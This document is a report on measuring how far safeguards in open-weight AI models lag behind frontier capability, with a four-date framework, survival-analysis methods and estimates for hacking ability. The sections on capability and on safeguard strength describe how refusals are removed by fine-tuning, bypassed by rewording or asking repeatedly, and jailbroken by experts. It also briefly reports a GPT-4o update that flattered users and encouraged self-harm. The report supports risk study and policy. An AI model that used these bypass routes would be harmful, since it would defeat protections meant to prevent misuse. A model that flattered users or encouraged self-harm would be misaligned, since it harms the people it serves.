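# Measuring how far safeguards in open-weight AI models lag behind frontier capability

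## Open weights, closed services and the two delays

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through a service the developer controls, such as a chat application or an interface for other software (an API). The most capable models have usually been closed, but open-weight models reach the same level some months later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put that delay at four to seven months for hacking skills in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Closed models that capable usually have some protection against misuse. Far fewer people have tried to measure whether comparable protection also reaches open-weight models, and how long that takes.

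### What a download contains

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions of text. Given a prompt, the model converts the text into numbers, combines them with its weights in successive layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Everything the model learns, including its refusals, is stored in the same weights.

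A model's weights take a lot of computing to produce but are easy to copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the sizes of two open-weight models that the company released in August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and took 2.1 million processor-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. Its file is 60.8 gibibytes, and the model runs on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller model's file is 12.8 gibibytes, and the model runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

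Anyone with such a file can run the model offline, without an account and without outsiders seeing the prompts. They can also inspect its internal computations, share copies, and change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes in its own format. Someone else might fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

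It is less clear how many people could do this with the largest models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that serving and fine-tuning a frontier-sized model takes enough hardware and expertise to concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. They also point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for others to download. Those who download it need little of that expertise, though they still need the hardware.

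People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a range of release options. The most closed models are unavailable to outsiders. Others are available through an app or an API, and customers can fine-tune some of these on the developer's servers. More open releases have downloadable weights, and the most open also include the training data and code, with no restrictions on use. Meta's Llama models have downloadable weights but come with a restrictive licence and without their training code, so most people in the field would not call them open source. The step from hosted access to downloadable weights matters most for misuse, because every request to a hosted model passes through a computer that the developer or its partner controls, including when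 a customer fine-tunes the model.

### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have forced anyone to switch to it.

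A closed service can also shut down quickly and completely. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that evening that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. It got a normal reply just before 6:58 pm Pacific time and an error message at 6:59. Access returned on 1 July.

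A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else stored or re-uploaded. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from August 2025, likewise says that halting downloads slows a model's spread but cannot undo its release. Because developers cannot withdraw or patch a model once it is published, they have to determine beforehand what it might do in other people's hands. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, did this with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. It gave vetted security partners access first, then opened the model more widely through an API, and published the weights only after safety evaluations.

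The power to withdraw a model also puts anyone who depends on it at risk of losing access, as Fable 5's customers did for nearly three weeks, and much of the case for open weights rests on avoiding that risk. AISI describes open-weight models as a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. Their users can keep sensitive data on their own machines and often pay less. AISI estimates that a long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. Groups that could never afford to train a large model can adapt one to a minority language or a specialised trade. Researchers gain access that an API does not give them, and outsiders can check a developer's claims. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 essay by a company that publishes such models, argues that the field knows how shallow refusal training is only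 because researchers could study open weights directly. Open weights also help defenders. The same essay notes that the winning team in a US government contest for automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Bengio and colleagues judge that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk of release, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

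### Capability, willingness and the service around the model

A model may be called "safe" because it lacks the ability to do harm, because it refuses harmful requests, or because the service around it stops harmful exchanges. A model can be safe in one of these ways but not another, and how much of its safety remains after someone downloads it depends on which kind it has.

A model's capability is what it can do when nothing holds it back, so testers remove obstacles such as refusals before measuring it. Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of them to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons-related and hacking tasks. These versions performed about as well as open-weight models that were already available. The company's case for release therefore did not depend on the models continuing to refuse harmful requests.

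A model's willingness means how it has learned to respond to a request, and implies no intention. It can vary a good deal with the wording. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2 on 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. It never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws without an openly malicious purpose, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model had the skill in both cases, but the requests differed in whether they looked like ones it had learned to decline.

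Services that run identical weights can still allow different uses. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together in June 2026, are the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5 with those safeguards lifted. In Anthropic's own tests, the safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to get around the safeguards.

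These differences correspond to two places where a developer can put safeguards. A model-level safeguard is trained into the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. An example is a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a bomb from household materials. A system-level safeguard runs outside the model, on the host's computers. Fable 5, for example, relies on classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller AI systems that check for risky requests and outputs. When a user asked for something the classifiers covered, the system passed the request to a less capable model and notified the user. Account bans and monitoring for patterns of abuse are also system-level safeguards.

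Downloaded weights include only the safeguards built into the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside them, but the person running the model decides whether to switch it on. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot restrict who uses the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing models with their safeguards removed, sorts safeguards by how much control they require over the environment the model runs in. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build systems with the model. It also told businesses that some would have to add their own safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's products. An open-weight model can therefore be well protected on one company's website and unprotected on a private server, which is where someone planning harm will run it.

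Model-level safeguards are also the easier ones to attack once someone has the weights. AISI notes that people with this access can often reverse refusal training easily. AISI did not need to do so when it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model that occasionally refused a hacking task, because asking again a few times was enough to get past the refusals.

### Two delays, measured separately

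An ability that first appears in a closed model turns up in downloadable weights some months later. The protection that surrounded it may arrive at the same time, later, or never. Protection that depends on a host controlling the model never reaches a privately run copy, whatever the developer intends. Whether and when protection inside the weights arrives is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between, say, biology and hacking.

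The delay in capability doesn't show how far safeguards lag, because capability tests usually exclude safeguards on purpose. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the leading closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, and its safeguard tests on the versions available to the public. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers for both kinds of test. If capability tests alone show that an open-weight model matches a closed one, the open-weight model could still have strong refusals, weak refusals or none.

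The two delays can also change independently. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that followed GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, scored higher than GLM-5.2 on preliminary hacking tests by AISI and CAISI. CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop attacks. GLM-5.2's had not either, so on this measure protection had not improved along with capability. There is also some evidence the other way, as CAISI thought GLM-5.2 might be more resistant to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to help with something its safeguards should block) than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

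Safeguards on closed models also change from one release to the next. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 has no safeguards that block hacking requests. An open-weight model that matches Opus 4.6 therefore lacks the monitoring and bans that a hosted service makes possible, but it isn't missing a blocking filter that Opus 4.6 had. An open-weight model that matches Fable 5 lacks much more protection. The protection gap depends on the capability level being compared, which a single figure for how many months open models trail doesn't show.

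A shorter capability delay can make matters worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, open weights match that ability nine months later, and the first open-weight model with comparable protection appears seventeen months after January. For eight months, the only open weights with that ability lack the protection. If the capability delay falls to five months and nothing else changes, this unprotected period grows to twelve months. Defenders also lose four months of what AISI calls preparation time, when they can use the best closed models to repair systems before the same ability circulates without the same safeguards. Anyone who downloaded the earlier open-weight model can still use it after the protected one appears.

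Several organisations produce the measurements. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Bengio and colleagues describe as combining scores from 39 benchmarks into one scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial and open models, publishes a similar Intelligence Index, and both indices track capability. AISI and CAISI test capability and also try to get past safeguards, sometimes on the same model within weeks of its release. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, does adversarial testing, including for developers. Thinking Machines brought it in as the outside tester to check whether Inkling would help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

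## How to define the gap so that it can be measured

Capability indices and safeguard tests both produce scores, so measuring a delay requires picking a score and finding the date when each kind of model first reached it. Sicherl (1999) defined this comparison for statistics in general and called it S-distance, the time between the dates when two series reach the same level of an indicator. The more familiar static gap is the difference between the two series on a single date. *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011) describes how, on a graph with time along the bottom, the static gap is a vertical distance and S-distance is a horizontal one.

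Most published figures for how far open-weight models trail are horizontal distances of this kind. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as D − T, where D is the date an open-weight model was released and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high.

A safeguard's arrival date should also count only if the model that has it is capable of helping with the attack it guards against. A weaker model doesn't need that protection, so the date it got the safeguard means little.

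### Four dates

Take a capability level *c*, such as solving a particular set of hacking tasks, and a safeguard strength *s*, such as holding out against a skilled attacker for ten hours. A model is "at *c*" if it reaches that level or a higher one, and likewise for *s*. The calculation needs four dates, filled in here with invented ones:

| | First model at *c* | First model at *c* with *s* |
|---|---|---|
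| Closed | $T_C(c)$: January 2025 | $T_C(c,s)$: April 2025 |
| Open-weight | $T_O(c)$: July 2025 | $T_O(c,s)$: none by December 2026 |

The capability lag compares the dates in the left-hand column, and the safeguard lag compares those on the right:

$$L_{cap} = T_O(c) - T_C(c) = 6 \text{ months}$$

$$L_{safe} = T_O(c,s) - T_C(c,s) > 20 \text{ months}$$

Subtracting one from the other and regrouping the terms gives

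$$L_{safe} - L_{cap} = [T_O(c,s) - T_O(c)] - [T_C(c,s) - T_C(c)]$$

The first bracket is the unprotected period, which has lasted more than 17 months in the example. The second bracket is the equivalent period for closed models, which was 3 months. The safeguard lag therefore exceeds the capability lag by more than 14 months.

This difference equals the unprotected period only when the first closed model at *c* has the safeguard from the start. If closed developers are slow to add the safeguard, the difference shrinks even though open-weight models are no better protected. The safeguard lag can also be shorter than the capability lag. If the open-weight model of July 2025 had come with *s*, the safeguard lag would have been 3 months, the capability lag 6 months, and the unprotected period zero.

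The safeguard lag measures how quickly open-weight developers match protection that a closed developer has already shown to be possible. The unprotected period is more useful for estimating misuse, because it depends only on what people can download and when.

### Waits that have not ended

In the example, December 2026 is only the date when the observer stopped looking, so the true safeguard lag is some unknown number above 20 months. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The problem is common in medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends, and researchers have standard methods for handling it.

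Averaging only the waits that have finished underestimates the gap, because longer waits are more likely to be unfinished on the day of the count. Suppose someone tracks five capability levels. For three of them, a protected open-weight model arrived 4, 8 and 12 months after the protected closed one. For the other two, no protected open-weight model has arrived after 10 and 20 months. The finished waits average 8 months. Counting the unfinished waits as if they had ended that day raises the average to 10.8 months, which is still too low because those two waits will grow.

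The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It uses each unfinished case for as long as someone has watched it and then drops it from the count. At every wait length where a safeguard arrived, the estimator takes the fraction of remaining cases that went on waiting, and multiplies these fractions together:

| Months waited | Cases still waiting and under observation | Event | Estimated share still without the safeguard |
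|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | Safeguard arrives | 4/5 = 80% |
| 8 | 4 | Safeguard arrives | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 10 | 3 | Observation ends | 60% |
| 12 | 2 | Safeguard arrives | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 20 | 1 | Observation ends | 30% |

The share falls below half at 12 months, so the estimated median wait is 12 months. The median of the three finished cases is 8 months.

Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured this bias in a simulation. They generated 1,000 waiting times with a true median of 25 and cut observation short at random, using settings that censor about 31% of cases on average. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median was 25.09, but dropping the censored cases lowered it to 22.06. The error was larger for long waits. The true upper quartile was 35.37, and dropping the censored cases gave 30.42. The bias would probably be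 worse for safeguards, where far more than a third of the waits may be unfinished.

*Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical statistics tutorial, says the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censored patients have the same prospects as those whom researchers continue to follow. That assumption is doubtful here because the waits observed for the shortest time are those for the newest capability levels, which may be harder to protect than older ones, or easier if developers have learned something. The cases also aren't independent, because one well-protected open-weight release could end the wait at several capability levels on the same day. With only a handful of linked cases, a Kaplan–Meier curve is mainly useful for avoiding an obvious mistake, and I wouldn't trust its median to the nearest month.

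If *s* includes monitoring or account bans, which need a host, the safeguard lag is infinite by definition. Reporting it as "more than 20 months" would be misleading because that would present the lag as censored, and Alligon and colleagues treat a censored case as one where the event will still happen, only later.

A date can also be missing because nobody ran the test. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering evaluation, which tests whether safeguards survive changes to the model. The evidence can then show only that no tested open-weight model has *s*, and an untested one may have had it for months. Counting untested models as unprotected makes the lag look longer than the evidence supports.

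The way cases enter a study can also inflate the estimate. If researchers begin tracking in 2026 and include only capability levels that still lack a protected open-weight model, they miss every level where protection came quickly. Survival analysts call this left truncation and correct for it by counting a case as at risk only from the day observation began.

### Choices that change the answer

Even with all four dates known, the same models can have different lags depending on whether the gap is measured in time or in score. Epoch AI reports that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The conversion between months and points depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Eight points take four months to cover at two points a month but eight months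 at one point a month, even though the gap in ability is the same. For safeguards, a score gap has the advantage that testers can measure it on any date, including while the time gap is still only a lower bound.

The measured gap also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. If its best-estimate score had to be strictly higher, the gap would be six months instead of four. Applied to safeguards, the lenient rule would make the gap look smaller when testing is weak. With only a few attempted attacks per model, almost any two safeguards are statistically indistinguishable, so the open-weight one would seem to have caught up.

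The lag also depends on the day it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. A lag measured to the current day grows by a day each day and drops when a new open-weight leader appears. If that happens every two months, the daily average is about a month longer than the lag on release days. The formulas above use release days, while Epoch AI averages over every day in its window, so their results aren't interchangeable.

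Both methods start from an open-weight model and look back for the closed model it matched. This works for capability because there is always a latest open-weight model to start from. But if no open-weight model has matched a safeguard, there is no release to look back from. The safeguard lag therefore has to be measured forward from the closed model, which makes censoring matter much more than it does for capability.

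Comparing models at the same date gives different results from comparing them at the same capability. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb. Fable 5, the leading closed model that month, scored 60. Comparing GLM-5.2's safeguards with Fable 5's shows what someone choosing a model in June would have found, but it mixes a difference in safeguards with a difference in capability. The four dates hold capability fixed, so GLM-5.2's safeguards should be compared with whatever safeguards closed models had at its capability level.

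That level depends on the kind of task. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on hacking, but only to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall. GLM-5.2 was released in June, so it lagged by about four months on hacking and six overall. AISI matched it to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. The choice of general index also matters. The blog post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a chart of the lag using Epoch AI's index instead of Artificial Analysis's, and the curve was noticeably different. For misuse, it makes sense to define *c* by the dangerous task itself and to use the same task when measuring *s*.

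The closed model's date can be its public release or the day its developer finished it internally. Raschka uses public availability and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI says that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate may understate the true gap. Suppose the closed model in the toy example was finished in October 2024, three months before its release. The capability lag then rises from 6 months to 9. The safeguard lag stays above 20 months, so the difference between the two lags falls from more than 14 months to more than 11. The unprotected period stays above 17 months because it depends only on the open-weight dates.

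A smaller ambiguity is which date counts as a model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and, in a staged release, made the weights public two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). For misuse, the measurement should start when the weights become public, because the developer controls access until then.

### Why safeguard strength is harder to put on a scale

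A capability test gives different models the same tasks and counts how many they solve, but the strength of a safeguard also depends on who is trying to get past it and for how long. A filter that stops a curious teenager may not slow down a professional. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes large differences between developers and between types of harmful request, with safeguards against biological misuse often much stronger than those in other areas. One system can therefore have stronger safeguards than another in biology and weaker ones in hacking, so ranking the two with a single number requires a judgement about which area matters more.

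Capability also can't be used as a proxy for the strength of a model's safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

The configuration also matters, because a test of the developer's own website is weak evidence about the downloaded model. A fair comparison gives attackers the same goal, skill and budget against closed and open-weight models, and lets them use whatever access each release allows. That usually means prompts for a closed service, but it includes fine-tuning for downloaded weights. Restricting all attackers to prompts would make the tests look more alike but leave out the main way in which open weights differ.

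Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a more formal account of when such comparisons work. They treat the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful, as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have, and what resources and information they can use. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own probability accurately. Otherwise, however large the samples, the exercise resembles comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

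### Four possible units

The refusal rate is the easiest unit to measure. Testers send a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many the model declines, so they can cover dozens of models and repeat the test for years. The result depends heavily on the requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking prompts. But it refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A model can also get a perfect refusal rate by declining everything, including a nurse's question about drug doses.

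Refusal rates also usually don't account for repeated attempts. Suppose a model refuses every prompt 95% of the time, independently at each attempt. Someone who asks twenty times gets at least one answer with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A model that always answers 5% of the prompts and never answers the rest has the same refusal rate, but asking it again makes no difference. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they made a model's answers to 100 harmful prompts more random. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, while the success rates of individual prompts changed a good deal.

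Expert hours to break a safeguard do capture persistence. AISI timed how long specialists took to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, for biological misuse. They broke one leading system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Another, released six months later, took them more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Hours are easy to understand, but they depend on which experts did the work and what they already knew, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. They also measure only the time to the first success. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, the next person needs minutes, unless the developer has patched the model. If the testers give up before finding a jailbreak, the result is another censored observation.

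AISI warns that its measure records whether the model complied, which doesn't show that the answer was accurate or that a novice could have used it. The same warning applies to refusal rates.

Cost to break adds up the money spent on wages, model usage and computing, so it can be used to compare a week of prompting with an afternoon of fine-tuning. It leaves out things that money does not readily buy, such as rare expertise, and the risk of getting caught, which is higher on a monitored service than on a private machine. It also changes with prices. If computing becomes cheaper, breaking an unchanged safeguard costs less, so a threshold set in dollars no longer means what it did a year earlier. A single figure also doesn't show that only the first group to strip a model of its safeguards has to pay the cost.

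Compute to undo applies only to open-weight models. It measures tamper resistance directly, as the amount of further training needed to remove a safeguard, in training steps or processor-hours. It does not cover jailbreaks that work through prompts alone, or the skill and data an attacker needs. The choice of attack matters as much as it does for expert hours, and *TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies of tamper resistance differ in their attacks, threat models and metrics. It provides a common test that runs nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models.

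Testing every model with the same set of attacks may not be enough to measure the gap. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined earlier experiments in which models trained without harmful data had seemed hard to tamper with. An unfiltered model could be given the same apparent resistance with little effort by changing its parameterisation, which is roughly the way its weights encode what it computes. So when a safeguard takes a lot of compute to undo, the reason may be that the weights are hard to train, and the model may still contain the harmful knowledge.

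These units can't be converted into one another, so a study has to choose one and set a threshold on it, and that threshold can determine the result. In AISI's tests, the safeguards on open-weight models failed much faster than those on the best-defended closed systems, but in about the same time as those on the less well-defended ones. Open-weight models had therefore already caught up if *s* is set at the level of the weaker closed systems, but not if it is set at seven hours of expert work on biological misuse.

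## How many months open-weight models trail in capability

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Indices that combine many mostly public tests give the shortest lags, while tests with secret questions give the longest, at eight to ten months. Estimates for hacking mostly fall between four and seven months, and there are hardly any estimates for biology.

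### How an index merges benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A single benchmark is a poor way to compare models over several years, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI gave several models 30 advanced school mathematics problems. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1% and GPT-5.5 got everything right, so the test could no longer measure how far apart they were. Averaging raw scores across benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and a model tested only on the hard ones would look weak.

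CAISI uses item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question from the same set of results. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The method assumes that the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

This is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

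This method can link models that took different tests. Suppose model A solves 75% of the tasks on an easy test and 25% of those on a hard one. Its odds of success are 3 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 3 on the hard one, a ninefold difference. Model B has taken only the hard test and solved half of it, so its odds are 1 to 1. Applying the same factor to model B gives predicted odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, on the easy test. CAISI used this method to estimate that DeepSeek's V4-Pro would score 32% on a full hacking benchmark, after running it on only some of the puzzles.

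On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Model B, whose odds on the hard test are three times model A's, would score about 190 points higher than model A. CAISI built its general scale from 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and fitted a separate scale for hacking. The separate scale matters because the formula gives each model a single ability score. If a model writes good code but plans badly, its general score depends partly on how many coding tasks the testers included.

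Epoch AI likewise fits a single statistical model to all the benchmark scores behind its index. It has a separate index for hacking that combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well an AI model builds exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

### Lags on general indices

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

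By May 2026 the average gap had risen to four months, or eight index points, which Epoch AI described as slightly larger than before. This is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the calculation had changed from averaging over score levels in October to averaging over days in May. The interval for the gap in points was 7 to 11, narrower than the 0 to 14 of the previous autumn.

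An eight-point gap suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace gaining eight points takes nearly seven months. Epoch AI's lenient rule for catching up probably explains most of the difference, since the stricter rule gives a lag of six months.

The uncertainty in individual scores is large enough for that rule to matter. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, has a best estimate of 151.6 and a range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, released three days later, has a best estimate of 158.2, which is inside that range. Epoch AI compares both models within the same resample, which removes some of the shared noise, but much of the noise remains. The four-month figure is therefore closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data than to a central estimate, and six months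 is a better guess at the typical lag on this index.

Raschka gets shorter lags from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a version of that company's scores designed to stay comparable over time. These are his lags on the days when the weights came out:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
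| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind, so a company that rules out Chinese models faces almost twice the lag. The 93-day lag is the relevant one for misuse, because someone planning harm can download whichever model is best.

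Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a check based on a different kind of measurement. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete about half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. Mozilla fitted trends to these data and put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. On this fit, closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5}$, or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. Claude Opus 4.6 can manage tasks of about 12 hours, and a model 4.4 months behind it would manage about seven. Mozilla describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction. Its report also puts the gap on Epoch AI's index at five points on 1 September 2026, which is a little over four months at 14 points a year.

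All these figures are for the largest open-weight models, which need data-centre hardware. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up. An August 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that they match the frontier within a year.

### Why secret tests give longer lags

The lag roughly doubles when the test questions are private. Researchers who compared 17 benchmarks one at a time in 2026 found that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of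 4.3 months. The full analysis uses about 110 such threshold crossings.

One possible reason is contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. This happens easily with public benchmarks because people discuss and copy them across the web, and developers have to filter those copies out. A contaminated score is a poor measure of how a model handles new problems of the same difficulty.

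Benchmark-specific training can have a similar effect without any copied questions. A developer who wants a high score on a public coding test can train on thousands of similar exercises and keep whichever version of the model scores best. The model gets better at that kind of exercise, but may not improve at other programming work. Epoch AI thinks this is a plausible reason why open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, and one reason its own estimate may be too low.

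Both practices affect closed models too. They lengthen the measured gap on private tests only if open-weight developers benefit more from them on public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that explanation. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI ran it on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, and on PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language:

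| | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on the public test and 36 on the private one. CAISI also found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai had named. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, since rewriting a whole program is a different task from repairing a fault and may be harder. The two closed models also rank in opposite order on the two tests.

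The 8-to-10-month figure could also be too high. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service and instead use another company's copy of the model, which can perform worse than the original if it is badly configured. Some private tests are also not fully secret. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and such access would make closed models look better. All three reasoning benchmarks in the comparison were private, so the effect of the kind of task is hard to separate from the effect of secrecy.

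The clock method leaves out any step that a closed model has passed but no open-weight model has reached. A survival analysis would include these unfinished waits. Omitting them doesn't change the measured length of the gaps that have closed, but it means those gaps can't predict how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model.

For misuse, the lag measured on private tests is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work, such as attacking a network that nobody has turned into a benchmark. The lag may be much shorter for an attacker with a routine task that resembles the public tests.

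### Hacking

The evidence is better for hacking than for any other dangerous capability, because government testers have run open-weight and closed models on the same tasks. In July 2026 AISI compared them on 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

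GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The hardest level had only eight expert tasks, so a difference there would have been easy to miss.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps from initial access to the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking.

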